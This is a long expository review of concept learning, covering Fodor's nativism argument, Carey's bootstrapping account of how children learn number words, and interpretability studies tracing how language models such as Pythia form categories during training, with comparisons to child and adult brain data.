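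Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, accepts that people can learn concepts by testing hypotheses, but denies that they must be able to think of a hypothesis before they test it. A beginner may hit a bullseye by luck without having the ability to hit bullseyes. Similarly, a learner that generates hypotheses at random may come across one that it could not have produced on demand. If the learner then labels the hypothesis, it can return to it at any time. This argument applies only to learners that rely on chance, as many computer models of concept learning do.

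Rule and Piantadosi reject the third premise. A computer stores a letter as bits, which are not themselves letters, and a concept could likewise be made of parts that are not concepts. They argue that any concept must have a structure of this kind if the mind is a computer. This removes Fodor's reason for thinking that the concept dog has no parts. However, it doesn't show that children assemble the concept from those parts when they learn it, and Rule and Piantadosi accept that it doesn't answer the 2008 version of Fodor's argument.

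Georges Rey defends Fodor by separating the concepts people possess from those they can currently use. In his sense, people possess any concept they could eventually use, so learning only lets them use concepts they already possessed. Carey objects that this makes Fodor's claim trivial, since nobody thinks people acquire concepts they could never acquire.

Most philosophers who emphasise innate knowledge no longer need Fodor's conclusion. *The Building Blocks of Thought* (Laurence and Margolis, 2024) defends a rationalist view in which many concepts, across many subjects, are either innate or acquired through rationalist learning mechanisms, which are roughly those with innate structure suited to learning about a particular subject. Laurence and Margolis's earlier paper, *Beyond the building blocks model* (2011), had already agreed with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts. But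 they posit more innate structure than many nativists do, and their *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate* (2024) argues that Spelke's six systems of core knowledge are too few. Their dispute with empiricists is therefore about how much specialised structure learning requires, and experiments can bear on that more directly than on Fodor's claim.

### How children learn what "seven" means

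Forming the concept of a kangaroo is easy because the child already has a general idea of what a kind is. Carey thinks some concepts are much harder to acquire because the child has no such framework for them. Her main example is exact number. The innate number systems she proposes cannot represent exactly seven. Grammar does not help either, since even languages with special forms for two or three things have none for seven.

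Carey proposes that learners do this through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after Quine. The learner first acquires a set of symbols that get their meaning only from their relations to one another, then uses existing knowledge to interpret them. For number, the symbols are the words of the count list.

Researchers track this process with the Give-a-Number task, in which an experimenter asks a child for, say, two toys. A "one-knower" gives one toy when asked for one, but takes every other number word to mean something like "some". The ages below are for children learning English.

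| Age | What the child understands |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 2 | Can recite the count list while pointing at things, but does not know how counting gives their number |
| Early in the third year | Knows the meaning of "one" |
| 7 to 9 months later | Knows "two" |
| Over the following months | Learns "three", and then often "four" |
| About 3½ | Understands that each word in the list means one more than the word before |

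At first, "one, two, three, four" has no more meaning for the child than "a, b, c, d". Separately, the child learns what the first few words mean. Carey and Mathieu Le Corre propose that the child stores a mental model of a single thing for "one", a pair for "two", and so on up to "four". The child can then apply "two" to any set that matches the stored pair, item for item. Infants can already match small sets in this way.

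The child now knows "three" both as a word for sets of a certain size and as the third word in the list. When the child counts three spoons, the last word is "three", which is also what the child would call the spoons without counting. This match prompts the child to compare the list with the sets and notice that moving to the next word goes with adding one spoon. The child then extends the pattern to the rest of the list and concludes that "seven" means one more than "six".

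Carey's evidence that this is a real change in understanding is that children perform consistently across tasks with very different demands. Children who cannot give an experimenter six toys also cannot use "six" to estimate the size of a set, or say how many things there will be if someone adds one to a set of six. A child classified as a "two-knower" on one task is also classified as one on the others. Forgetfulness or careless counting would be unlikely to produce this consistency.

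Studies of the Pirahã of the Amazon, who have no count list, found no sign that they represent larger numbers exactly. Studies of deaf people who communicate with gestures they invented themselves found the same. These deaf people live among people who count, so their difficulty is less likely than the Pirahã's to come from having no use for exact numbers.

The change is probably more gradual than the table suggests. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, Carey accepts newer evidence that some children know that later words in the count list mean larger numbers before they know that each word means exactly one more than the one before. A child who passes the task still doesn't have a complete idea of number. Children connect the count list with their estimates of quantity about six months later, and they realise that there is no highest number only after that.

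### Whether the final step is circular

Lance Rips and his colleagues object that the final step presupposes much of what it should explain, because the child must already be able to think "one more" to conclude that each word means one more than the last. Rey similarly argues that the child's evidence from the first four words would also fit a rule in which each word adds one up to "four" and two after that, so something must already make the child favor the correct rule.

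Carey answers the charge of circularity by arguing that the child starts with "one more" only as a procedure. When an infant is tracking two crackers and another appears, its mental model gains a third symbol, but the model contains no symbol for three or for adding one. In learning to count, the child puts into words something that was previously only part of how the system worked. As for Rey's problem, Carey thinks researchers have to find out by experiment what makes children favour some rules over others.

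Rips and Hespos also argued that if bootstrapping can get from the old concepts to the new ones, it must be possible to translate between them. Carey replied that the child constructs a new language whose concepts the old one cannot express, so translation is impossible.

The distinction between a procedure and a concept weakens the charge of circularity, because an infant can add an item to a mental model without thinking about numbers. But it does not explain the crucial comparison between the words and the sets. Rule and Piantadosi note that whether the resulting concept is really new depends on which comparisons the child could already make, and Carey does not specify those comparisons.

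### Learning to count as learning a program

In 2012, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman published a model of number learning in which each hypothesis is a short computer program that takes a set of things and produces a number word. The model builds these programs from 15 basic operations and concepts, including a test for whether a set has exactly one member and a way to move to the next word in the count list.

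The model receives sets of one to ten things, each paired with the correct word. Small numbers are much more common, as they are in parents' speech. It weighs hypotheses as Xu and Tenenbaum's learner does, treating shorter programs as more plausible beforehand and adding a penalty for recursion, which means that a program uses itself as one of its steps. The model eventually learns this recursive program:

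- If the set has exactly one member, answer "one".
- Otherwise, remove one member, run the program on the remaining set, and answer with the next word in the list.

Given three spoons, the program removes one to leave two, then another to leave one. It returns "one" for the last spoon, so it returns "two" for the pair and "three" for the full set.

Before finding this program, the model learns "one", "two", "three" and sometimes "four" in order, as children do. It then learns the remaining words together. It does this by testing hypotheses built from concepts it already has, as Fodor's first two premises require. The stages in children's learning therefore don't show that children learn in any other way.

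Carey objects that the model starts with explicit concepts of the smallest set sizes and a powerful logic that includes recursion, although nobody has shown that toddlers have either. Its designers also chose the relevant operations in advance. Even with that selection, its search covers more than 11,000 hypotheses, and including the rest of what a child knows would make it far larger.

The two accounts also make different predictions. In the model, knowing "one" plays no part in learning the recursive program, and a learner acquires the program sooner by hearing larger number words used for sets. In Carey's account, the child needs the meanings of the first few words to interpret the list. Researchers could give some children extra practice with sets of two and three and others extra examples of larger sets, then see which group reaches the final stage sooner.

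A parrot called Alex provides some evidence against the model. Irene Pepperberg had taught him words for sets of one to six things, in an irregular order and without teaching him to count. She and Carey then taught him names for the written numerals 7 and 8, and that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. Alex had never seen either numeral paired with a set. When first asked how many treats were in a set of seven, he gave the correct word. When asked to pick out sets of seven or eight by colour, he was right 11 times out of 12.

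The model could not have learned the way Alex did, because he had no count list and no examples of the new words paired with sets. But his training was also consistent with 7 meaning any number above six, so he must have been inclined to expect each new number to be one more than the last. His success shows that an animal can learn a number word without anyone confirming its guess. It doesn't settle the dispute about circularity, because Alex may already have had some idea of "one more". He was also a single bird with about 30 years of training.

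### When one concept becomes two

Children keep their earlier ways of representing number when they learn to count, but Carey argues that in other cases they have to replace the concepts they began with. She calls two systems of concepts incommensurable when neither can express the beliefs formed with the other.

Many children are confident that a small piece of polystyrene foam weighs 0 grams. Carey thinks this is because they have a single concept, degree of heaviness, that does not distinguish weight from density. An adult can say that a log is heavier than a nail but that the iron in the nail is denser than the wood. A child with only the single concept cannot express this contrast. Adults find the child's concept equally hard to use, because it treats two properties that can vary separately as one. Early researchers in Florence had a similar concept that did not distinguish heat from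 temperature.

Carol Smith developed a course that helps pupils make the distinction. She asks pupils who think a grain of rice weighs nothing to explain why 50 grains weigh something, and shows them that a sensitive balance can weigh even a fingerprint. She also gives them a formula:

density = weight ÷ volume

At first, the formula is a placeholder, like the count list. Pupils who understand division can see that one quantity equals another divided by a third, but they have no separate concepts of weight and density to connect with the words. Smith therefore uses diagrams in which boxes stand for volume and dots stand for weight. An object with 12 dots in three boxes is heavier than one with eight dots in two boxes, but both have four dots per box and therefore the same density. Pupils then use the diagrams to explain why objects of the same size can have different weights and why some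 things float.

These children answer consistently when they sort materials, put objects in order and measure them. This is Carey's best evidence that they do not just lack information about small weights or use "heavy" loosely. Children's understanding of matter is also closely related to their understanding of fractions, and pupils who think of number as infinitely divisible tend to think the same of matter and weight. But better teaching or general ability could improve both, so the correlation is weaker evidence that one change helps cause the other. The course combines puzzles, measurements and diagrams, so its success would not show which of these produced the new concepts.

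### What a network's architecture already contains

Gradient descent looks like a counterexample to Fodor's first premise, that all learning is hypothesis testing, because it trains a network without stating any hypotheses. Carey says that hypothesis testing requires a learner to consider alternatives and use evidence to choose among them. A network in ordinary training has only one set of weights at a time, so by this standard its learning is closer to the way an indigo bunting learns to find north from the stars than to the way a scientist tests hypotheses.

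Rule and Piantadosi describe how Fodor's argument can still apply to a neural network. The architecture fixes every set of weights the network could have. Each set is in effect a hypothesis about how to get from inputs to outputs, and training selects one of them. However long training continues, the network cannot learn a function that none of these sets computes.

A very small network illustrates the point. Suppose its output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit that computes h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) cannot do this. Each weight has to be 1 to give the right answer when only its own input is 1, but then the output is 2 when both inputs are 1. Adding a layer with two units solves the problem:

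h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = max(0, h₁ + h₂)

If both inputs are 1, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and so is the output. If only one input is 1, the output is 1.

Fodor's supporters can point out that no amount of training would have taught the single unit the function, and that the larger network could learn it only because someone gave it more units. His opponents can reply that the larger network's weights are random before training, so it can learn the function but does not yet compute it.

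The dispute depends on what counts as having a hypothesis. If a learner has to represent a hypothesis before testing it, gradient descent does not test hypotheses, and the first premise is false. If every possible set of weights counts as a hypothesis, the first premise is true of networks. But the second premise then holds only if the network already "has" everything it could learn, which is how Rey uses "possess". The conclusion then becomes the trivial claim that a network cannot learn what it is unable to learn.

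The range of possibilities can also be enormous. A network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2<sup>16,000</sup> possible settings, although many compute the same function. Specifying one setting takes 16,000 bits of information, which come from the random starting weights and training, not from the architecture. Rule and Piantadosi similarly describe learning as selecting useful computations from all the possible ones. They note a related argument by Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that a machine with fixed rules of operation could still learn, because the rules it acquired would be of a different kind.

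They also argue that people cannot gain expressive power in theory, because a human mind with unlimited time and memory could already carry out any computation. But real minds have limits, and learning can extend what they can do. Someone who can combine at most five symbols at once cannot form a concept that requires six. If they learn two groups of three symbols as single units, they can form the same concept by combining those two units.

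The comparison with networks therefore supports a limited form of nativism. Every learner needs some initial structure, which restricts what it can learn, but this does not imply that the learner starts with a concept of dogs. Adding units can expand what a network can learn, as in Rakison and Lupyan's networks for older infants, but Fodor would have counted such growth as maturation.

Networks trained by gradient descent do not confirm Carey's account either, because most of them do not first memorise a list of meaningless symbols and then interpret it. Researchers could train a network in this order, first on the count list and then on sets paired with only the words "one" to "four". If the network then used "seven" correctly without having seen it paired with a set, the result would show that a learner can get from a list of words to exact numbers without testing explicit hypotheses. The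 researchers could repeat the training with different architectures to find out how much the result depends on the architecture.

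## How categories form inside a language model during training

Saxe and colleagues proved that one very simple kind of network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones. Researchers can check whether a real language model does the same by comparing checkpoints saved during training, but they first have to find the categories among thousands of unlabelled numbers inside the model. Their methods for doing this measure different things, which partly explains why they disagree about what a model learns first.

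### Reading a category with a probe

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. A linear probe is a separate classifier that uses this list to predict something about the token, such as whether the token is a noun. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies every number by a weight and adds the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers train the probe's weights and leave the model unchanged.

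A high score might mean that the model has sorted words into nouns and verbs. But a layer's activity usually also reveals which word the model is processing, so the probe might simply have memorised that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to correct for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the labels follow no pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The corrected score is

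selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested the method on ELMo, an early language model, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network's accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because the network learned the random labels almost as well. Correcting for this can also change which layer looks best. With linear probes, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second was more selective, at 31.4.

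*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the task is unnatural and rewards pure memorisation. Selectivity is still useful for detecting memorised words, but it doesn't measure exactly what a model has learned about grammar.

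Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a layer's activity seven small language models need. They split the activity into components, kept some of them, put the simplified activity back into the model and measured how its predictions changed. They kept 73 per cent of the available components when choosing them to reproduce the activity itself, but only 6.6 per cent when choosing them to preserve the model's predictions. With this smaller set, accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, although the simplified activity missed about 96 per cent of the original variation.

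These figures are medians at one setting of the method, and the ratio would differ at another. The researchers also tested only one prediction per passage, so some of the discarded activity may matter for other predictions. Still, a probe could easily detect a category in the large part of a layer's activity that hardly affects the next word.

### One list of features for many checkpoints

Unlike a probe, which can find only the categories that a researcher thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder finds features without a list specified in advance. It relies on the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units, because each feature can be a pattern across many units. The autoencoder learns a large set of these patterns and reconstructs the network's activity for each token from only a few of them. A person or another language model then examines the texts that activate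 a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.

Separate autoencoders for two checkpoints would produce two unrelated lists, so a researcher could not easily tell which feature in one corresponds to which in the other. The crosscoder avoids this by learning one list for all of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it to compare layers and models, and other researchers then applied it to checkpoints. Its input is the activity that the same token produces at every checkpoint:

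f = max(0, E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

x̂<sub>c</sub> = D<sub>c</sub>f + b<sub>c</sub>

Here x<sub>c</sub> is the activity at checkpoint c, f is the shared list of feature activities, and x̂<sub>c</sub> is the reconstruction. Each checkpoint has its own encoder weights, E<sub>c</sub>, and decoder weights, D<sub>c</sub>, while b and b<sub>c</sub> are constants that training adjusts. Training minimises

loss = sum over checkpoints of ‖x<sub>c</sub> − x̂<sub>c</sub>‖² + λ × sum over checkpoints and features of f<sub>i</sub>‖D<sub>c,i</sub>‖

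The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every feature that contributes to the reconstruction, which keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. D<sub>c,i</sub> is the pattern that feature i adds at checkpoint c, and its length, ‖D<sub>c,i</sub>‖, measures the feature's strength at that checkpoint.

An example with one feature and one token shows why. Let x be the strength of a pattern at some checkpoint and r the strength the crosscoder reconstructs, which equals f times the decoder length. The loss is (x − r)² + λr, which is lowest when r = x − λ/2, or when r = 0 if x is smaller than λ/2. The table uses invented strengths, with λ = 0.3 and f = 2.

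| Checkpoint | Strength of pattern, x | Reconstruction, r | Decoder length, r ÷ f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| Late | 3 | 2.85 | 1.425 |

At the early checkpoint, the pattern is so faint that including it would give a higher loss than leaving it out. As the pattern strengthens, the feature's decoder vector grows longer, so researchers can plot that length across checkpoints to follow the feature through training.

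Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked this measure by training linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature would be active. The probes' errors fell as decoder length rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. Decoder length is therefore a good guide to whether a linear probe can read a feature at a checkpoint, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that feature.

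Features that seem to belong to only one checkpoint need more careful interpretation. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared different models and found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things. If the same happens with checkpoints, some apparently new features may be artifacts of the method.

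### When features appear

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, language models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model's training lasted 143,000 steps, with about 2 million tokens per step. For the smaller model, the longest list of features had 98,304 entries, or 128 for every unit in the layer.

Some features existed before training, since even random weights respond differently to different words, but these mostly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. Some appeared abruptly and others gradually. Around step 1,000, the patterns for most features also changed direction so much that their earlier and later versions were almost unrelated. The crosscoder could still match them because it identifies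 a feature by the tokens that activate it.

The model's predictions improved rapidly before most of these features formed. Ge and colleagues found that during this period the model learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and that its loss approached the lowest value possible from those statistics alone. They therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a later feature-learning phase.

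In the second phase, simpler features tended to come first. Features that respond to the preceding token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that respond to a repeated sequence or depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that unites varied contexts. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in timing.

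*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) tracked features by subject area rather than by complexity, using a larger model, Pythia-12B. Features for numerical and formal subjects became active early, perhaps because such language is common in the training text, and those for most other subjects followed gradually. Because the study used a sparse autoencoder trained only on the last checkpoint, it could show when the model's final features first became active, but could not find features that the model formed and later lost.

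### From word fragments to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied which features affect a model's behavior at each stage of training. They chose subject-verb agreement, in which a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after a plural subject. For each feature, they estimated how much setting its activity to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across the checkpoints. For example, effects of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at three checkpoints would give shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

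The table shows these shares for some of the features in Pythia-1B after training on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

| What activates the feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
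| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, many of the most influential features responded to particular words or fragments, while later ones more often responded to grammatical classes. The model's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from about 50 per cent to over 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but new features kept gaining influence. OLMo-1B, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, showed a similar trend over a longer period. A model can evidently keep reorganising internally after its accuracy on a fairly simple test has stopped improving.

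BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, initially had a separate feature for the main verb in English, and later relied more on features that several languages share. Some shared features already had influence after 6 billion tokens, including one for relative pronouns such as "who" and the Spanish "que". In comparisons of pairs of checkpoints, however, early features for such pronouns were specific to one language. The overlap among the most influential features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly before rising well above its initial level. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the ones it did share responded to punctuation or brackets.

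The trend from narrow to general features is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers labelled only the ten most influential features at each checkpoint, and they acknowledge that labelling is partly subjective. Many early features had no clear interpretation. The estimates of influence come from gradients and may differ from the effect of removing a feature. The "woman" feature also regained influence late in training, so the model did not simply replace specific features with general ones.

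### Where the loss is sensitive

Crosscoders show which features a model has at a checkpoint, but not whether the training objective is acting on them then. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They studied 12 properties of words and their contexts, such as part of speech, word frequency, and the broad kind of thing a noun names. For each property, they trained a linear probe and used its weights to define a subspace, the set of directions in a layer's activity that carry information about the property.

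They then calculated how steeply the loss would change if the layer's activity changed slightly in each direction. This is the gradient. Concept Energy compares how much of the gradient is in the property's subspace with what a random subspace and a control task would give:

share = squared gradient inside the subspace ÷ total squared gradient

engagement = log₂[share ÷ (k ÷ d)]

Concept Energy = engagement for the real property − engagement for the control

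If the layer has d dimensions and the subspace has k, a random subspace would contain a share of k ÷ d on average. For example, if the layer has 1,000 dimensions and the subspace has 10, the expected share is 1 per cent. If the actual share is 8 per cent, engagement is log₂(8 ÷ 1), or 3. If a control probe trained on random word labels gives a share of 2 per cent, its engagement is 1. Concept Energy is the difference, 2, which means that the loss is four times as concentrated on the real property as on the control.

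Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B and compared it with the probes' selectivity. Concept Energy's first clear peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. This suggests that the loss becomes sensitive to a property's directions before the property becomes much easier for the probes to detect.

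But the first of several peaks is likely to come early, so this way of timing the event favours the result. Wang and colleagues also tried two other definitions. The table gives the number of properties for which Concept Energy came before, at about the same time as, or after the rise in selectivity.

| Event in Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: before / same / after | Pythia-1B: before / same / after |
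|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half the cumulative total | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

There is therefore fairly good evidence that the loss first becomes sensitive to a property early, but most of that sensitivity does not reliably appear before selectivity rises.

About 45 per cent of the Concept Energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak. For word frequency in Pythia-1B, Concept Energy rose, fell and rose again, even though probes could still detect the property. The loss may keep acting on a property the model has already learned, perhaps because the model has to adjust it as other features change.

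Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy does not show that a model relies on a property. Their word frequency results illustrate the difference between encoding information and using it. The models' predictions matched word frequencies most closely at training step 128 or 256 and then moved away from them as the models learned to use context, but probes could still detect word frequency long afterwards.

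These results also complicate Ge and colleagues' division of training into two phases. In Pythia-410M, probes for whether an upcoming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest at about step 300, well before most crosscoder features appeared. A model may therefore learn some grammatical categories during the phase that Ge and colleagues describe as statistical. The two groups mostly used different sizes of Pythia, though, and a probe can combine weak signals that a crosscoder would leave out.

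### Knowing a category before showing it

A model's answers also depend on its output weights, which turn the activity of the last layer into a score for each possible next token. Each token has its own row of weights, and its score is

score = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

where h₁ and h₂ are activities in the last layer and w₁ and w₂ are the token's weights. Training adjusts these weights too, so a model may represent something before its output weights can express it.

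Suppose a model's last layer has only two units, and their activities are 1 and 2 after the words "The keys to the cabinet". If the weight for "are" minus the weight for "is" is 0.3 for the first unit and −0.2 for the second, then the score for "are" minus the score for "is" is (1 × 0.3) + (2 × −0.2) = −0.1, and the model predicts "is". If training changes the second difference to 0.2, the total becomes 0.7, and the model predicts "are" from the same activities.

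In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a gap in Pythia-6.9B between encoding whether a subject is singular or plural and using that information to choose a verb. By training step 512, a probe could identify the subject's number almost perfectly, but the model still chose between verbs no better than chance. Probes given only the prompt's words stayed near chance, so the first probe was reading something the model had computed.

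To track how the output weights changed during training, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder directly to the weights, without using any text. In the three Pythia models they tested, the weights reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through training. A similar early peak in OLMo-2-7B was not statistically significant.

They also tested whether the rows of weights grouped words by meaning, using 35 broad categories from the WordNet dictionary database, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the probes' median accuracy rose from chance (50 per cent) to 87 per cent. The probes could detect all 35 categories by step 1,000, and in control tests, word frequency, word length and similar information did not explain the result.

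He and colleagues also trained three small models from scratch that differed only in how fast the output weights learned. When these weights learned faster, the gap between the probe and the model's answers closed sooner, but final losses hardly differed. The researchers ran each condition only once, on models with 31 million parameters. The results are good evidence that how fast the output weights learn can affect when an ability becomes visible, but not that it matters as much in larger models.

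The finding affects how to interpret Bayazit and colleagues' results for Pythia at 1 billion tokens (about step 500). They measured a feature's influence on the model's answers, so a general feature might already have been present but had little influence because the output weights could not yet use it. Infants present a similar problem, since their brains distinguish animate from inanimate things months before their looking behaviour does.

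### Which categories come first

Several other studies found that general categories come first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked the next-word predictions of GPT-2 small during training. When the model learned a grammatical construction, behaviour common to a class of words appeared before behaviour specific to individual words. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a model learned an artificial language with three levels of category. Plots of its internal activity showed the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. The researchers had built this hierarchy into the language, so the result may not apply to ordinary text. For simple stories, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports a hierarchy that separates verbs from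 other words before distinguishing their tenses, as progressive differentiation would predict.

These findings conflict with Bayazit and colleagues' less than they seem to, because the features and the categories are "specific" in different senses. Bayazit and colleagues' early features are specific because they respond to particular strings of letters, such as "-ans", which ends some plural nouns but also occurs in words that are not plural. A category such as "dog" is specific because it is a narrower kind of "animal". A model could form broad classes of words while using a few letter strings to choose the right verb. He and colleagues found that the typical WordNet category became readable from Pythia-1B's output weights at step 512, close to the checkpoint at which Bayazit and colleagues found detectors for fragments. The same model seems to have had both broad categories and very specific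 features at about the same time.

The order in which form and meaning develop also depends on how they are measured. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) concludes that Pythia models master the forms of words before their meanings. It measures the development of meaning by how closely a word's internal representation resembles its final version, and finds that this development starts well after 1 billion tokens. But a model can separate animals from tools while its representations are still far from their final versions. If all the representations later rotated together, their similarity to the final versions would change, but the categories would stay the same.

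None of these results can be compared directly with the order in which infants learn categories, so the evidence from Pythia does not show that language models learn kinds of things in the opposite order. In studies of infants sorting toys, "general" means a broad kind, such as animal, and "specific" means a kind within it, such as dog. Bayazit and colleagues studied grammar, and recorded which internal features affected a model's choice between verbs. A closer human comparison would be whether children learn grammar from particular phrases or from abstract classes of words, a debate that Jian and Manning address.

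A fairer test would use the same hierarchy for both. Researchers could extend He and colleagues' probes from animals in general to dogs, rabbits and birds, and record when the probes could first detect each distinction. They could also test when the model started to use each distinction, for example when it first extended a made-up fact about one dog to other dogs but not to rabbits. Words for broad and narrow categories would need to be equally common in the training text, since a model might otherwise learn a distinction early just because the words for it appeared more often.

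The order could also depend on a model's size. All these studies used small open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same patterns occur in frontier systems. Applying the methods to those systems would require access to their checkpoints and much more computing power. Training a crosscoder takes more computing power as the number of checkpoints increases, and Bayazit and colleagues expected difficulties with many comparisons in models above 7 billion parameters.

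## How concept structure settles in adults and in trained models

Developers stop training a language model at some point, and its weights then stay fixed. Human learning has no such end point, although most adults seem to have finished learning what a dog is. A concept can be called settled when one person's use of it no longer changes, so that she calls the same things "alive" at 40 as she did at 20, or when different people have come to agree about it. A concept can also look settled while an older version survives and affects some answers but not others.

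Two people may each use the word "tool" consistently for decades and still disagree about whether a ladder is one. Answers may also change for reasons other than a change in the concept. For example, He and colleagues found that changing only a language model's output weights could change its choice between "is" and "are".

### From eight-year-olds to adults

*Vision Models Capture Complementary Representations in Children That Converge in Adults* (Bersch, Schaumlöffel and colleagues, 2026) compared EEG recordings from 16 eight-year-olds, 11 twelve-year-olds and 20 adults as they looked at pictures of faces, toys, scenes and body parts. For 48 of the pictures, 12 of each kind, the researchers calculated how much the brain's response differed between each pair every four milliseconds.

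They then compared these tables with simple model tables, much as O'Doherty and colleagues did for infants. One separated the four categories, another separated animate from inanimate things, and two more recorded differences in brightness and in individual pixels. Between 130 and 310 milliseconds after a picture appeared, agreement with the category and animacy tables was about twice as high in adults as in children. Agreement with the brightness and pixel tables was weak at every age.

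Categories such as faces and toys seem to account for more of the brain's response as children grow up. The boundaries of these categories have probably not moved, since eight-year-olds already know what faces and toys are. But noise could produce some of this pattern, because children tend to move more during a recording, and a noisier recording agrees less well with any model table. The weak results for brightness and pixels don't rule this out, since a correlation close to zero could double without anyone noticing. The statistical tests also shuffled the pictures, not the participants, so they provide little evidence about whether other children would respond the same way.

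Bersch and colleagues also compared the recordings with five vision networks. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, already agreed with the eight-year-olds' brain activity. The other four, which learned from pictures without captions, agreed robustly only with the adults'. These comparisons of timing are fragile, because the researchers tested 176 moments without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about nine would be significant by chance.

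A more careful analysis removed from CLIP's table everything that a picture-only network of the same design could predict. What was left still correlated with the eight-year-olds' brain activity, at 0.12. This small correlation suggests that CLIP captures something about children's vision that the picture-only network does not. CLIP also kept an advantage in children over a network that had the same design and learned from the same pictures. But the two networks had different training objectives, and Bersch and colleagues say that they cannot isolate the effect of language, so the comparison does not establish that language has shaped how children see. At every age, much of CLIP's agreement with the brain came from the division into categories and into animate and inanimate things.

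The study therefore moderately supports the idea that categories come to organise the brain's response more strongly between age eight and adulthood. It does not show that one adult's arrangement of the pictures matches another's, or that the change stops in adulthood, which would require comparing adults of different ages.

### Childhood beliefs that adults keep

In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested whether adults who have learned a scientific theory give up their earlier beliefs. They asked adults with years of science education to judge as quickly as they could whether statements were true. Some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", were true on both a child's view and a scientist's. Others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", were true only on the scientist's. Both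 kinds described the same sort of relation, so neither should have been harder to understand.

Across ten subjects, including astronomy, genetics and germs, the adults were slower and less accurate when the two views conflicted. They knew the right answers, so the most likely explanation is that the earlier belief persisted and they had to overrule it. But the interference may not come from a childhood theory. People say all their lives that the sun rises and sets, and this way of talking could by itself slow them down.

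Similar evidence exists for the concept of being alive. Many young children deny that plants are alive. In *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge* (2009), Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill asked people to decide quickly whether things were living. Undergraduates had more difficulty with plants than with animals. Biology professors did too, though to a lesser degree, and ignorance can't explain their difficulty because they study living things for a career.

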